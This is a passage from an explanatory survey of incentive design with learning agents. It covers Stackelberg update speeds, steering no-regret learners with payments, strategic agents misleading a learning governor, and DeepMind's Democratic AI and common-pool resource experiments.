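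Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that how often each side updates determines who leads in the Stackelberg game. They study decision-makers that use a model to classify people or messages, while the people affected adapt to get a better result. If an email provider leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers write messages that get past it, so the provider leads and the spammers follow. If the provider instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will respond to each new message. The spammers then lead, even though the provider has more computing power.

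Ride-sharing drivers have used this reversal. Zrnic and colleagues cite Möhlmann and Zalmanson's observations of drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and returned when fares had risen.

### When the governor is much slower

A slow governor sees how agents behave once they have adapted to its rule, which is what it needs to know as a leader. Zrnic and colleagues prove that it can then learn the best rule without knowing the agents' goals. It repeatedly tries a small change to its rule in a random direction, lets the agents adapt, and uses the resulting loss to adjust the rule. After T rule changes, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many changes.

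The proof assumes that the governor's loss, measured after the agents have responded, is a convex function of the rule. It also assumes that the agents are no-regret learners, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and that they have enough time to learn between rule changes. For agents that follow the gradient of a well-behaved objective, a fixed number of updates per rule is enough, provided they continue from where they left off when the rule changes and the governor's steps keep shrinking.

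The governor does not have to stop between changes. The second theorem by Vasileiou and colleagues lets it adjust its charges while the agents are still learning, under conditions on the size aₖ of the agents' k-th learning step and the size βₖ of the governor's:

Σ aₖ = Σ βₖ = ∞, Σ (aₖ² + βₖ²) < ∞, and βₖ/aₖ → 0.

The first condition keeps either side from stalling before it reaches its limit, and the second makes the steps shrink quickly enough for both sides to settle. The third separates the two timescales. Late in training, while the agents' steps add up to a given total, the governor's add up to almost nothing, so the agents face a nearly constant rule. If the agents' steps shrink as k^(−2/3) and the governor's as 1/k, for example, the governor's step is a tenth of the agents' after 1,000 updates and a hundredth after a million.

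Under these conditions, the gap between the agents' behaviour and the equilibrium for the current charges shrinks to zero, and the charges converge to the social optimum. The governor skips any update that would take the charges outside the region it knows to be safe. Vasileiou and colleagues show that these skips do not prevent convergence, but give no convergence rate.

Slow rule changes mean a long wait, and a governor whose steps have become tiny also cannot respond if the agents' costs suddenly change. These proofs assume that such conditions stay fixed. A regulator in a changing market would have to keep its steps above some minimum size and accept that it never settles exactly on the best rule. The regulator also has no control over how fast traders learn, although it can slow itself down.

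### When both sides move at the same speed

If a governor updates as often as the agents do, it measures their behaviour while that behaviour still partly reflects earlier rules. Like the governor in the diplomats game, it may therefore attribute the behaviour to the wrong rule.

*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that simultaneous updates can still lead to the best rule if the governor accounts for how the agents respond to it. In each round, the agents take one step towards higher payoffs, and the governor then takes one step based on the hypergradient, which includes the agents' response. The governor calculates the hypergradient as if the agents had already reached equilibrium, so the result is inaccurate at first, but the error disappears as they approach it.

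Liu and colleagues have the governor and the agents update equally often, but shrink the governor's steps as 1/k and the agents' as k^(−2/3), the same rates as in the example above. They prove that the expected squared distance between the incentives and the best ones shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/3). Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many rounds. If the agents choose probabilities, such as the share of trips on each route, the proven rate is only k^(−2/7), and a tenfold reduction takes about 3,200 times as many rounds.

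They tested how much step sizes matter by setting tolls on 20 roads in a model of the Sioux Falls road network, with random noise in the drivers' costs. The schedule from the theorem, in which the governor's steps shrink faster than the drivers', converged fastest and most steadily. Schedules in which the drivers' steps shrank as fast as the governor's, or faster, did worse. The method also mixes a little random choice into the drivers' routes, so that no route's probability reaches zero too early. Without this mixing, the method failed after a few rounds.

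A second test involved setting emission taxes for 100 competing firms. The simultaneous method took 2.1 seconds of computing time, compared with 11.3 and 71.6 seconds for two methods that calculated the equilibrium before every tax change. It made more tax changes, 813 compared with 626 and 519, but each one took much less time to compute.

These guarantees require that each set of incentives have a single stable equilibrium and that the governor's objective be strongly convex in the incentives. Without strong convexity, the method may stop at a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall. The governor must also know how each agent's marginal payoff changes with everyone's actions and with the incentives.

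### When the governor is much faster

A fast governor measures what the agents are doing now and adopts its best reply before they move again. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the agents are no-regret learners whose updates vary smoothly with what they observe, the average results approach those of the game in which the agents lead. The governor needs a reliable way to find its own best reply, but it doesn't need a model of the agents. However, it can no longer shape their behaviour by committing to a rule before they act.

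Both sides can benefit. Suppose a lender uses data to predict how much applicants will repay, and applicants can inflate that data by up to 2 units. The two orders of play give these results in a version of Zrnic and colleagues' linear model.

| | Lender leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Units by which applicants inflate their data | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the lender gives to the data | 0.2 | 0.5 |
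| Applicants' gain in predicted repayment | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lender's avoidable loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If the lender commits first, the applicants inflate their data as much as they can, so the lender gives the data little weight. If the applicants move first, they inflate less, because further inflation would make the lender trust the data less. Zrnic and colleagues prove similarly that in logistic regression, a common classification method, neither side ever does worse when the agents move first.

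However, the model treats all applicants as one player. A single applicant barely affects the lender's next model, so they would gain by inflating as much as possible, even if everyone else held back. The ride-sharing drivers had to coordinate to influence the price. Without coordination or some other restraint, a governor that lets its agents lead may still face full manipulation.

A governor that relies on a threat can also do worse by following. In the repeated game from the previous section, a fast governor that always chose its best reply would never retaliate, so the agent could safely defect.

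Frequent updates do not help much if the information is old. Itkin's learning regulator could change its force at every step, but it was responding to how the agents had behaved six steps earlier. The theorem for fast governors does not cover this case because it assumes that the governor sees the agents' current behaviour and almost reaches its best reply before that behaviour changes.

Zrnic and colleagues also assume that only the governor can choose its speed. If the agents can choose theirs too, and both sides prefer to lead, each side has a reason to move more slowly than the other. The researchers point out that this could prevent the two sides from interacting at all.

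## Steering agents whose learning method is unknown

A stock exchange cannot inspect its traders' algorithms, but it can reasonably expect traders not to repeat the same costly mistake forever. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows that a governor can use small payments to steer agents toward a chosen equilibrium while assuming little more than this about how they learn.

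### Regret and the steering problem

An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. For agent i after T rounds, Zhang and colleagues define it as

Regᵢ(T) = [ maxₓ Σₜ vᵢ,ₜ(x) − Σₜ vᵢ,ₜ(xᵢ,ₜ) ] / (P + 1).

Here xᵢ,ₜ is the strategy the agent used in round t, and vᵢ,ₜ(x) is what strategy x would have earned in that round, including payments, given what the others did. Payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1, and P is the largest payment the governor may make in a round. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than T. If total regret is √T, the average regret per round is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

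The governor knows the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret, but not how they choose their strategies. In each round it can add a non-negative payment for each agent, which can depend on what everyone does. It wants the agents to play a particular equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. It succeeds if departures from this equilibrium become ever rarer and the average payment shrinks to zero.

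### A stag hunt with payments

This stag hunt uses the payoffs from *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 gathers** | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

There are two equilibria: both agents hunt, or both gather. Hunting is the better choice only if the other agent hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so agents that start out cautious will probably end up gathering.

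Suppose the governor promises a payment of 1 to any agent that hunts while the other gathers. Hunting now earns 1 whatever the other agent does, while gathering earns at most 0.8. Each round of gathering therefore earns an agent at least 0.2 less than hunting would. If its total shortfall over T rounds is at most √T, it can gather in at most 5√T rounds. That is at most 500 of the first 10,000 rounds (5%) and 5,000 of the first million (0.5%). The governor pays an agent only when the other one gathers, so the average payment to each agent per round is at most 0.05 over the first 10,000 rounds and 0.005 over the first million.

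In other games, an agent may lose nothing by leaving the target equilibrium, so the governor adds a small bonus α for playing the target action. A larger bonus costs more, but a smaller one lets no-regret agents deviate more often, and the governor has to compensate the others each time. The average payment is at most about α + ε/α, where ε is proportional to the average regret, and this sum is smallest at α = √ε. If total regret over T rounds grows as √T, the bounds on payments and deviations shrink as T^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

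### Why a fixed budget is not enough

In the stag hunt, the average payment shrinks but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee success. Suppose the governor has 100 to spend and both agents gather. To give either agent a reason to hunt, the governor must offer more than 0.4 for hunting alone. Each time it does, one agent can hunt, collect the money and go back to gathering. The budget runs out after at most 250 such rounds, and the agents then gather forever. They still count as no-regret learners, because their mistakes in those rounds add up to a fixed amount and gathering is a best reply in every other round.

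This is a worst case. Agents that learn gradually might come to hunt more than two-thirds of the time while the payments last, and would then keep hunting after they end.

### Games with several moves

The stag hunt is a normal-form game, in which all agents choose once and at the same time. In an extensive-form game, agents move in sequence and may not know all the earlier moves. A strategy then also specifies what an agent would do in situations that never arise in play, and the results depend on whether the governor can see those parts of the strategy.

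| Game | What the governor sees | Largest payment per round | Bound on the average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | actions | constant | T^(−1/4) |
| Extensive-form | complete strategies | constant | T^(−1/4) |
| Extensive-form | only the moves made | grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) |

In the last case, a tenfold reduction in the bound takes 100 million times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues use another stag hunt to show why the largest payment has to grow. At random, either one of 100 agents hunts alone or all of them hunt as a group, and no agent knows which. An agent hunting alone gets 0.5 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In a group hunt, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and no one gets anything.

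Suppose everyone chooses hare. The governor could pay agents for choosing stag when they hunt alone, but it would have to keep paying at the same rate after everyone had switched to stag. Its other option is to pay an agent that starts a group hunt with stag and sees the next agent choose hare. This happens to an agent only a hundredth as often as it hunts alone, so the payment must exceed 50 to make up for a loss of 0.5. The required payment rises with the number of agents, so for any fixed limit on payments, there is a game in which the governor cannot pay enough.

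Payments alone may also fail if the target requires agents to randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a governor can reach such targets if it also recommends an action to each agent. It can work out the best equilibrium while it steers, with a bound of T^(−1/6), if it sees the agents' complete strategies. They leave open whether it can do so in extensive-form games when it sees only their moves.

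They tested the method on three-player poker, a small version of Battleship, a ride-sharing game, and a game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff. The theorem's settings were too extreme to use, so they fixed the largest payment and adjusted the bonus to the agents' distance from the target. Payments of 8 or less usually brought the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments worked faster but cost more. All the agents learned with the same standard algorithm, CFR+, which does not try to exploit the governor. The experiments show that steering can be much cheaper than the theorems suggest, but they do not test the range of agents that the theorems cover.

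### Agents that consider only the present

Huang and colleagues object that keeping regret low usually requires an agent to process its whole history, whereas people give too much weight to recent experience. They assume instead that agents are Markovian, so that an agent's next policy depends only on its current policy and current rewards:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ),

where r is the agents' own reward and uₜ the governor's payment. The governor knows the game and can see the agents' policies. It does not know the learning rule f, but it has a finite list F of candidates that includes the true one. It can simulate each candidate as often as it likes, but gets only one run of T steps with the real agents. Before that run, it looks for the steering strategy that maximises

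(1/|F|) Σ_f E[ β g(π_T₊₁) − Σₜ c(πₜ, uₜ) ],

where g scores the agents' final policies, c is the cost of the payments, and β sets how much the result matters compared with the cost. The strategy may depend on everything the governor has seen so far, so it already specifies how to react as evidence about f comes in. If β is large enough, and some strategy can bring the agents very close to the goal under every candidate rule, the chosen strategy also brings them close under every candidate. No other strategy can then improve the cost or the result for one candidate without making something worse for another.

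In one experiment, two agents played the stag hunt and learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1.0. The governor had 500 steps. The table shows how often it brought the agents within 0.01 of the best result, with the average cost in brackets.

| Governor's strategy | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
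| Updates its belief about the rate | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

A governor that wrongly assumes agents learn slowly overpays by almost half, and one that wrongly assumes they learn fast usually fails. The adaptive strategy avoids most of the overpayment and most of the failures, though it only had to distinguish between these two types of learner.

When there are many possible learning rules, calculating the best steering strategy is impractical, so Huang and colleagues have the governor identify the rule first and then steer. They tested this with ten agents, some of which learned more slowly whenever payments exceeded a threshold and so collected payments for longer. Each agent had one of two thresholds or none, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An agent with a threshold behaves exactly like a normal one until payments exceed it, so the governor has to offer more than the threshold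 to tell them apart. A governor trained to choose informative payments identified the agents almost perfectly after 30 steps, while one that chose payments at random needed more than 300.

### When the governor must also learn what agents want

The governors above know the agents' payoffs, which they need to identify equilibria. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) removes this requirement by inferring the payoffs of no-regret agents from their responses to payments and signals. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the governor learns the game, computes a good equilibrium, and then steers the agents to it. Its average payments, the agents' departures from its recommendations, and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink to zero.

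*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also studies agents that pay a charge per unit, like the factory that chose x = 3 − p. If the governor knows that the factory's private cost is quadratic, it can find the right charge after trying two others. The factory chooses 3 when the charge is 0 and 2 when it is 1, so a charge of 2 should lead to the target of 1. Repeating one charge would not reveal how strongly the factory responds. The records of past charges contain random errors, so the governor has to keep experimenting. It alternates between random charges, which improve its estimates, and the charge that should produce the target according to those estimates.

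The governor's regret is the sum over time of the squared distance between the agents' actions and the target. It grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t, so average regret shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3). The proof assumes that agents play their best reply immediately, that each agent's cost depends only on its own action and is a strongly convex polynomial, and that the target lies inside the permitted range. It also assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. Simulations with three agents matched the predicted rates, but in further runs with a single agent, average regret hardly fell when the random charges varied too little.

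Once the governor has estimated the costs, it can calculate the charge for a new target at once, which the social-gradient method cannot do.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that affect one another through a shared environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The environment changes linearly with the agents' actions, and all costs are quadratic. At the start of each season, the governor announces taxes and subsidies, and the agents respond with the equilibrium plan for the whole season. The governor then observes their behaviour with some noise and updates its estimates. It also adds random variation to the taxes and subsidies, and reduces that variation from season to season.

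The average excess social cost shrinks to zero. So does the average net budget, which means taxes pay for the subsidies in the long run. The governor must know how the environment works and how noisy its observations are, and the game must have a unique equilibrium. The guaranteed rate depends heavily on n, the number of variables that describe the environment. With the best schedule, the bound on the excess cost after H seasons shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)). Reducing this bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many seasons with one variable and 100 billion times as many with five.

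*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) gives the governor its own stake and defines social welfare as the sum of the governor's reward and a single agent's. Suppose a detour costs the agent 2 and spares the governor 5 in pollution damage. The governor must pay the agent 2 to take it, which leaves the governor a gain of 3, the same as the gain in welfare. A governor that always pays the smallest sufficient amount can therefore maximise welfare by maximising its own net reward.

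The governor first searches for these smallest payments by holding each offer fixed for a batch of episodes, observing how often the agent accepts, and adjusting the offer. It then uses a no-regret learning method to choose which actions to pay for. Helou concludes that total welfare falls short of the optimum by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. This result assumes that the agent's regret grows no faster than T^κ for some κ below 1, that each batch includes enough visits to every state, and that batches are long compared with T^κ. As printed, however, the regret condition measures the agent against the best policy without payments. An agent that ignored every payment would satisfy it, so the theorem needs a benchmark that includes payments. The simulation shows that a fixed subsidy for a detour reduces pollution and raises welfare, but it does not test the search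 for payments.

In practice the governor has to pay slightly more than 2 to break the tie. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) calls such extra payments nudging and analyses them as protection against agents that depart from the predicted response. In the paper's experiments, a governor trained by deep reinforcement learning came close to equilibrium even without nudging.

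### Agents that mislead a learning governor

The regret formula compares an agent's earnings with what other strategies would have earned from the same payments. It doesn't account for how different behaviour could have led the governor to offer different payments, so a far-sighted agent may be able to gain by influencing them.

Suppose the governor does not know that the detour costs the agent 2. The governor first offers 3. If the agent accepts, the governor concludes that it can pay less and offers 2.1 from then on. If the agent refuses, the governor offers 4 from then on. Accepting earns the agent 1 now and 0.1 in every later round, while refusing earns nothing now and 2 in every later round. Over ten rounds, an honest agent, which accepts, makes 1.9 and a dishonest one, which refuses the first offer, makes 18. The dishonest agent still counts as a no-regret learner, since it turned down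 a good offer only once.

The algorithm of Vasileiou and colleagues may be especially vulnerable to manipulation by agents, because the governor updates its estimates only in the rounds with random charges, which become rarer over time. An agent that recognised those rounds could distort its responses in them and behave normally in the rest. The proof excludes this behaviour by assuming that agents always play their immediate best reply.

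The problem can be serious in repeated auctions, where a seller offers one buyer an item every round and adjusts the price based on the buyer's decisions. According to *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), the seller's lost revenue must grow at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon, which is the number of rounds with later ones discounted. If the buyer values future rounds as much as the present one, no pricing algorithm can bring the average loss to zero. A seller that set prices at random would soon learn what the buyer is willing to pay, because the buyer has no reason to lie when its decisions don't affect later prices. But using this knowledge to set prices would give the buyer a reason to lie, so the seller cannot profit from it.

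Sellers can do better against buyers that discount the future. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presents an algorithm that deters buyers from rejecting prices they are willing to pay. Its losses are within a factor proportional to log T of the theoretical minimum, where T is the number of rounds.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab et al., 2022) proposes a more general remedy, making the governor react less to what agents do. Suppose the agent in the detour example discounts each round by a factor of 0.9. If the governor reacts in the next round, the agent loses 1 by refusing but receives later gains worth 17.1. If the governor reacts only after D rounds, those gains are worth 1.9 × 0.9ᴰ / 0.1, which is less than 1 once D reaches 28, so the agent no longer benefits from lying.

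Any algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices can work with such a delay if the governor runs 28 copies of it in turn. Each copy handles every 28th round and reacts only to the results of those rounds. Each copy then has only a 28th of the data, and the governor's regret can be up to 28 times as high. The algorithm must also tolerate small errors, because agents may still depart slightly from their best reply.

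Updating in batches can achieve the same effect sooner. If the governor raises its offer only after the agent has refused for a whole batch, the agent must give up 1 in every round of that batch to get the raise. In this example, a batch of 11 rounds is enough to make lying unprofitable. Helou's requirement that batches be long compared with the agent's regret works similarly, because an agent that lied throughout a batch would exceed its permitted regret. Batches also avoid the swings that delay caused for Itkin's regulator.

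Slow updates help less against patient agents. If each round lasts a day and the agent discounts the future by 5% a year, a batch in the detour example would have to last about 21 years. With many similar agents, the governor could instead base each agent's offer on how the others respond, so no agent could raise its own offer by refusing. This would fail if the agents coordinated their refusals, as the ride-sharing drivers did when they logged off together.

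## Learned rules for groups of people

Most of the agents in the previous sections were programs. When the agents are people, a governor cannot put them through thousands of trials, and it is harder to say what it should maximise because people disagree about what is fair. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, addressed both problems by training a governor on computer models of human players, with the number of votes it could expect from them as its governance utility.

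### An investment game with unequal players

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One of them, the randomly chosen "head", always gets 10. The other three, the "tails", get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Each player privately divides their coins between their own account and a joint fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the governor then divides all of it among the four players.

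Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three familiar ways of dividing the fund. The table shows the payouts under each rule if the head has 10 coins, the tails have 4 each, and everyone contributes all their coins.

| Rule | Players receive | Head gets | Each tail gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times what they contributed | 16 | 6.4 |
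| Liberal egalitarian | shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player does best by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards contributions relative to what each player started with, but it can lead the head to stop contributing. In the example, the head keeps 10 coins by contributing nothing, and would end up with fewer by contributing any amount while the tails contribute everything.

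A first experiment with 756 people produced the expected behaviour. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tails with 2 or 4 coins learned to contribute more, but their heads did not.

### Votes as the governance utility

In the later experiments, each group played ten rounds with equal shares and then ten under each of two rival rules. The players then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. If three of the four chose rule A, the group had a 75% chance of playing under A. Every vote shifted the odds by the same amount, so nobody had a reason to vote against their real preference.

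To train a governor on votes, the researchers needed a model of how people vote. In pilot games, the best predictor was a player's relative payout, which is what the player received from the fund divided by the player's endowment. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are player i's total relative payouts under the two rules, the model gives the probability of a vote for A as

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(Aᵢ − Bᵢ))).

The governor maximised the sum of these probabilities over the four players, averaged over many games. Suppose rule A pays a player one coin more per round than rule B. Over ten rounds, the extra coins are worth 2.5 to a tail with 4 coins, who then votes for A with a probability of 97%. They are worth only 1 to the head, who votes for A with a probability of 80%. The voting model therefore favours rules that pay poorer players.

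It also ignores the coins that players keep. A tail player who contributes 4 coins and gets 4 back is no richer than one who keeps them, but only the first player's 4 coins are counted. In principle, a governor could win modelled votes by passing more money through the fund without making anyone better off.

The number of votes a rule wins also depends on which rule it is up against. Majorities can prefer rule A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no rule beats all the others. Koster and colleagues checked for such cycles in a simulated tournament between the three standard rules and mixtures of them. They found none, and the liberal egalitarian rule won, so they trained the governor against it.

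### Training on imitated players

The researchers trained the governor as follows:

1. They collected pilot games from about 4,000 people under a variety of rules and endowments.
2. They trained neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds to predict a player's next contribution from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. They checked the predictions on 384 new people.
3. They let these virtual players play ten-round games under the governor and under the liberal egalitarian rule, calculated the votes, and adjusted the governor to win more of them. They made 10,000 such updates, each based on 512 games per rule.
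4. They tested the governor on real people, added the new games to the data, and repeated the process.

The governor's only inputs were the current round's endowments and contributions. It had no memory and was designed to treat all four seats alike. The researchers chose these limits partly to keep the result simple enough to describe.

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty for free riders. It pays players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

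### How people voted

The next table shows the share of votes for the learned rule, based on the counts in the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). The "rational" rule came from a governor trained without human data.

| Coins per tail | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" |
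|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All | 66% | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| Votes | 776 | 740 | 1,768 | 736 |

The published article gives 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, but these counts add up to 3,284, which also fits the article's overall total.

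The learned rule beat every rival overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and depended on the endowments. In the most unequal groups it lost, with 44% of the votes. Koster and colleagues combine these groups with the next most unequal ones and report no reliable difference, but they used one-sided tests that could detect only a win by the learned rule. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, yet the learned rule got 60% of the votes against one and 65% against the other, which gives an idea of the noise.

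For the "rational" rule, the researchers replaced the imitated players with simulated ones that adjusted their contributions to raise their own immediate earnings. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule paid mainly the tails. When people played under it, the heads soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, including the tails. With equal endowments, the two rules were about equally popular. Data from people therefore seem to matter most when endowments are unequal. By comparison, The AI Economist trained its "Camelback" taxes on simulated agents alone before applying them to human players.

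In a final experiment, 61 former players acted as governors and earned £2 for each vote they received. They governed groups in which one player had 10 coins and the other three had 4 each. The learned rule won 62% of the votes against them. The human governors responded less to contributions than the learned rule did, and they gave too little to players with 4 coins who contributed most of them. However, they had practised on three full games with virtual players, while the learned rule had trained on about five million.

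### Minorities and majorities

Koster and colleagues argue that with voting, researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose an objective for each problem. But a rule can win three votes out of four by neglecting the fourth player, and concern for fairness may not stop the other three from voting for it. In the preprint's survey, the best predictor of a vote was which rule the player expected to be better for them personally.

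The researchers reply that the problem is less acute in their game because the majority is the disadvantaged group, as it is in real income distributions. They concede that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere, and suggest changing the objective to address this, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. They present the method as a way to find policies people might like, and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

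Their results suggest a limit to the first reply. The "rational" rule neglected the head and failed because the head could withdraw the largest contribution to the fund. A poor minority would have no such leverage. A constraint could protect it, but researchers would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, making some of the choices that were supposed to be left to voting.

### From imitations to real people

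The governor may learn to exploit errors in the imitated players, as with Wang's model of the agent. These errors are most likely under rules unlike those in the training data. Koster and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting games under many rules, including earlier versions of the learned one, and by repeating the training and testing. They also trained the governor on more endowments than they later tested.

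The imitations predicted the overall winner of each comparison. But against the liberal egalitarian rule, they predicted that the learned rule would get 51% or 52% of the votes at every level of inequality, while its real share ranged from 44% to 65%. They missed the learned rule's loss in the most unequal groups.

The tests also lasted only ten rounds per rule, in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. Over months, players might agree to contribute just enough to avoid the penalty, or heads might lose patience with a rule that costs them money. Short tests can also miss that an effect fades. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default for how much to take from a shared resource. A high default increased the amount they took and a low one reduced it, but both effects faded, and the beneficial effect of the low default faded faster.

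A frozen rule without memory at least gives players no way to influence future rules. If the governor kept retraining on their games, far-sighted players could gain by misleading it, like the agent that refused the first payment for a detour.

### Sustaining a common resource

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, applied the same approach to a resource that people can exhaust. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the governor hands out some or all of them to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. The pool then changes to

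new pool = min(200, old pool − amount handed out + 1.4 × amount returned).

If the governor hands out all 200 units and the players return five-sevenths of them, the pool refills completely. The group can then keep about 57 units per round for as long as the game lasts. A player who returns less earns more at first, but if everyone does so, the pool shrinks and the game may end early.

The governor's objective was now the total that the players kept over 40 rounds, rather than votes, and it had a memory of the game so far. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate people, using data from 537 human games, and then trained the governor on these simulated players. They compared it with equal shares, shares proportional to what each player had just returned, and an even mixture of the two. Each rule governed 40 groups of new players.

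| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Gini index of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The article does not make clear whether the 55% refers to all the learned rule's games or only to those that lasted, in which case the figure is 36% of all games. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so could never return anything again. The learned rule also excluded such players, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full, and when the pool was low it favoured players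 who returned more. Total earnings under the learned rule were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that behaves similarly. It gives equal shares a weight of

w = (pool / 200)²²

and proportional shares the remaining weight. The exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The weight on equal shares is 100% at 200 units, 32% at 190 and 10% at 180. If equal sharing began earlier, players who had dropped out would receive too little to take part again.

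In a second experiment, the formula produced earnings similar to the learned rule's, with less inequality. The researchers then trained new imitated players on a larger set of 990 games, and trained a new governor on those players. In a test with 80 groups per rule, the new governor produced higher total earnings than the formula, but also more inequality. This is consistent with its training objective, which counted every unit equally, whoever received it.

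The players clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. However, the researchers told one group how the formula worked and told the other only that the governor's goal was for everyone to earn as much as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the formula partly because it had been explained to them. Still, the governor with the higher governance utility would probably have lost a vote, so whether the objective is earnings or votes matters in practice.

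In a last experiment, on adaptation, eighty groups played three games in a row, half under the new governor and half under the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the governor. They fell under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told the players in those groups how much they could sustainably keep. The governor thus passed a longer test than the voting rule had, but still only in a single session. All the participants were from the United Kingdom or the United States.

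### A planner for simulated networks

Real communities often share many overlapping resources instead of a single pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 players in a network, each with a pool that they share with their neighbours. Players contribute either to all the pools they belong to or to none, and cannot contribute if they have too few resources. The governor divides each pool among its members and tries to maximise the players' average resources.

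These players are not based on human data. In each step, a player picks a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)).

If a neighbour earned 2 more than a player, for example, the player copies that neighbour 88% of the time. Equal shares led to almost no cooperation. Proportional shares kept about half the players cooperating, with a Gini index of about 0.65.

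The governor could not learn a good rule without help. Its poor early decisions led players to defect, and they rarely went back to cooperating, much as high random taxes stopped the AI Economist's workers from working. Oin and colleagues therefore had the governor imitate simple rules first, including one based on the formula from the human experiments, and withdrew this guidance halfway through training. They counted a training run as a success if more than 90% of players cooperated.

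| Rules used as teachers | Governor imitates them | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and formula | no | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| Equal, proportional and formula | yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

In the second row, the teachers ran some of the training games, but the governor had no incentive to copy them. Success thus depended on both imitation and a good rule to imitate, and the governor learned to refine a rule that people had already found.

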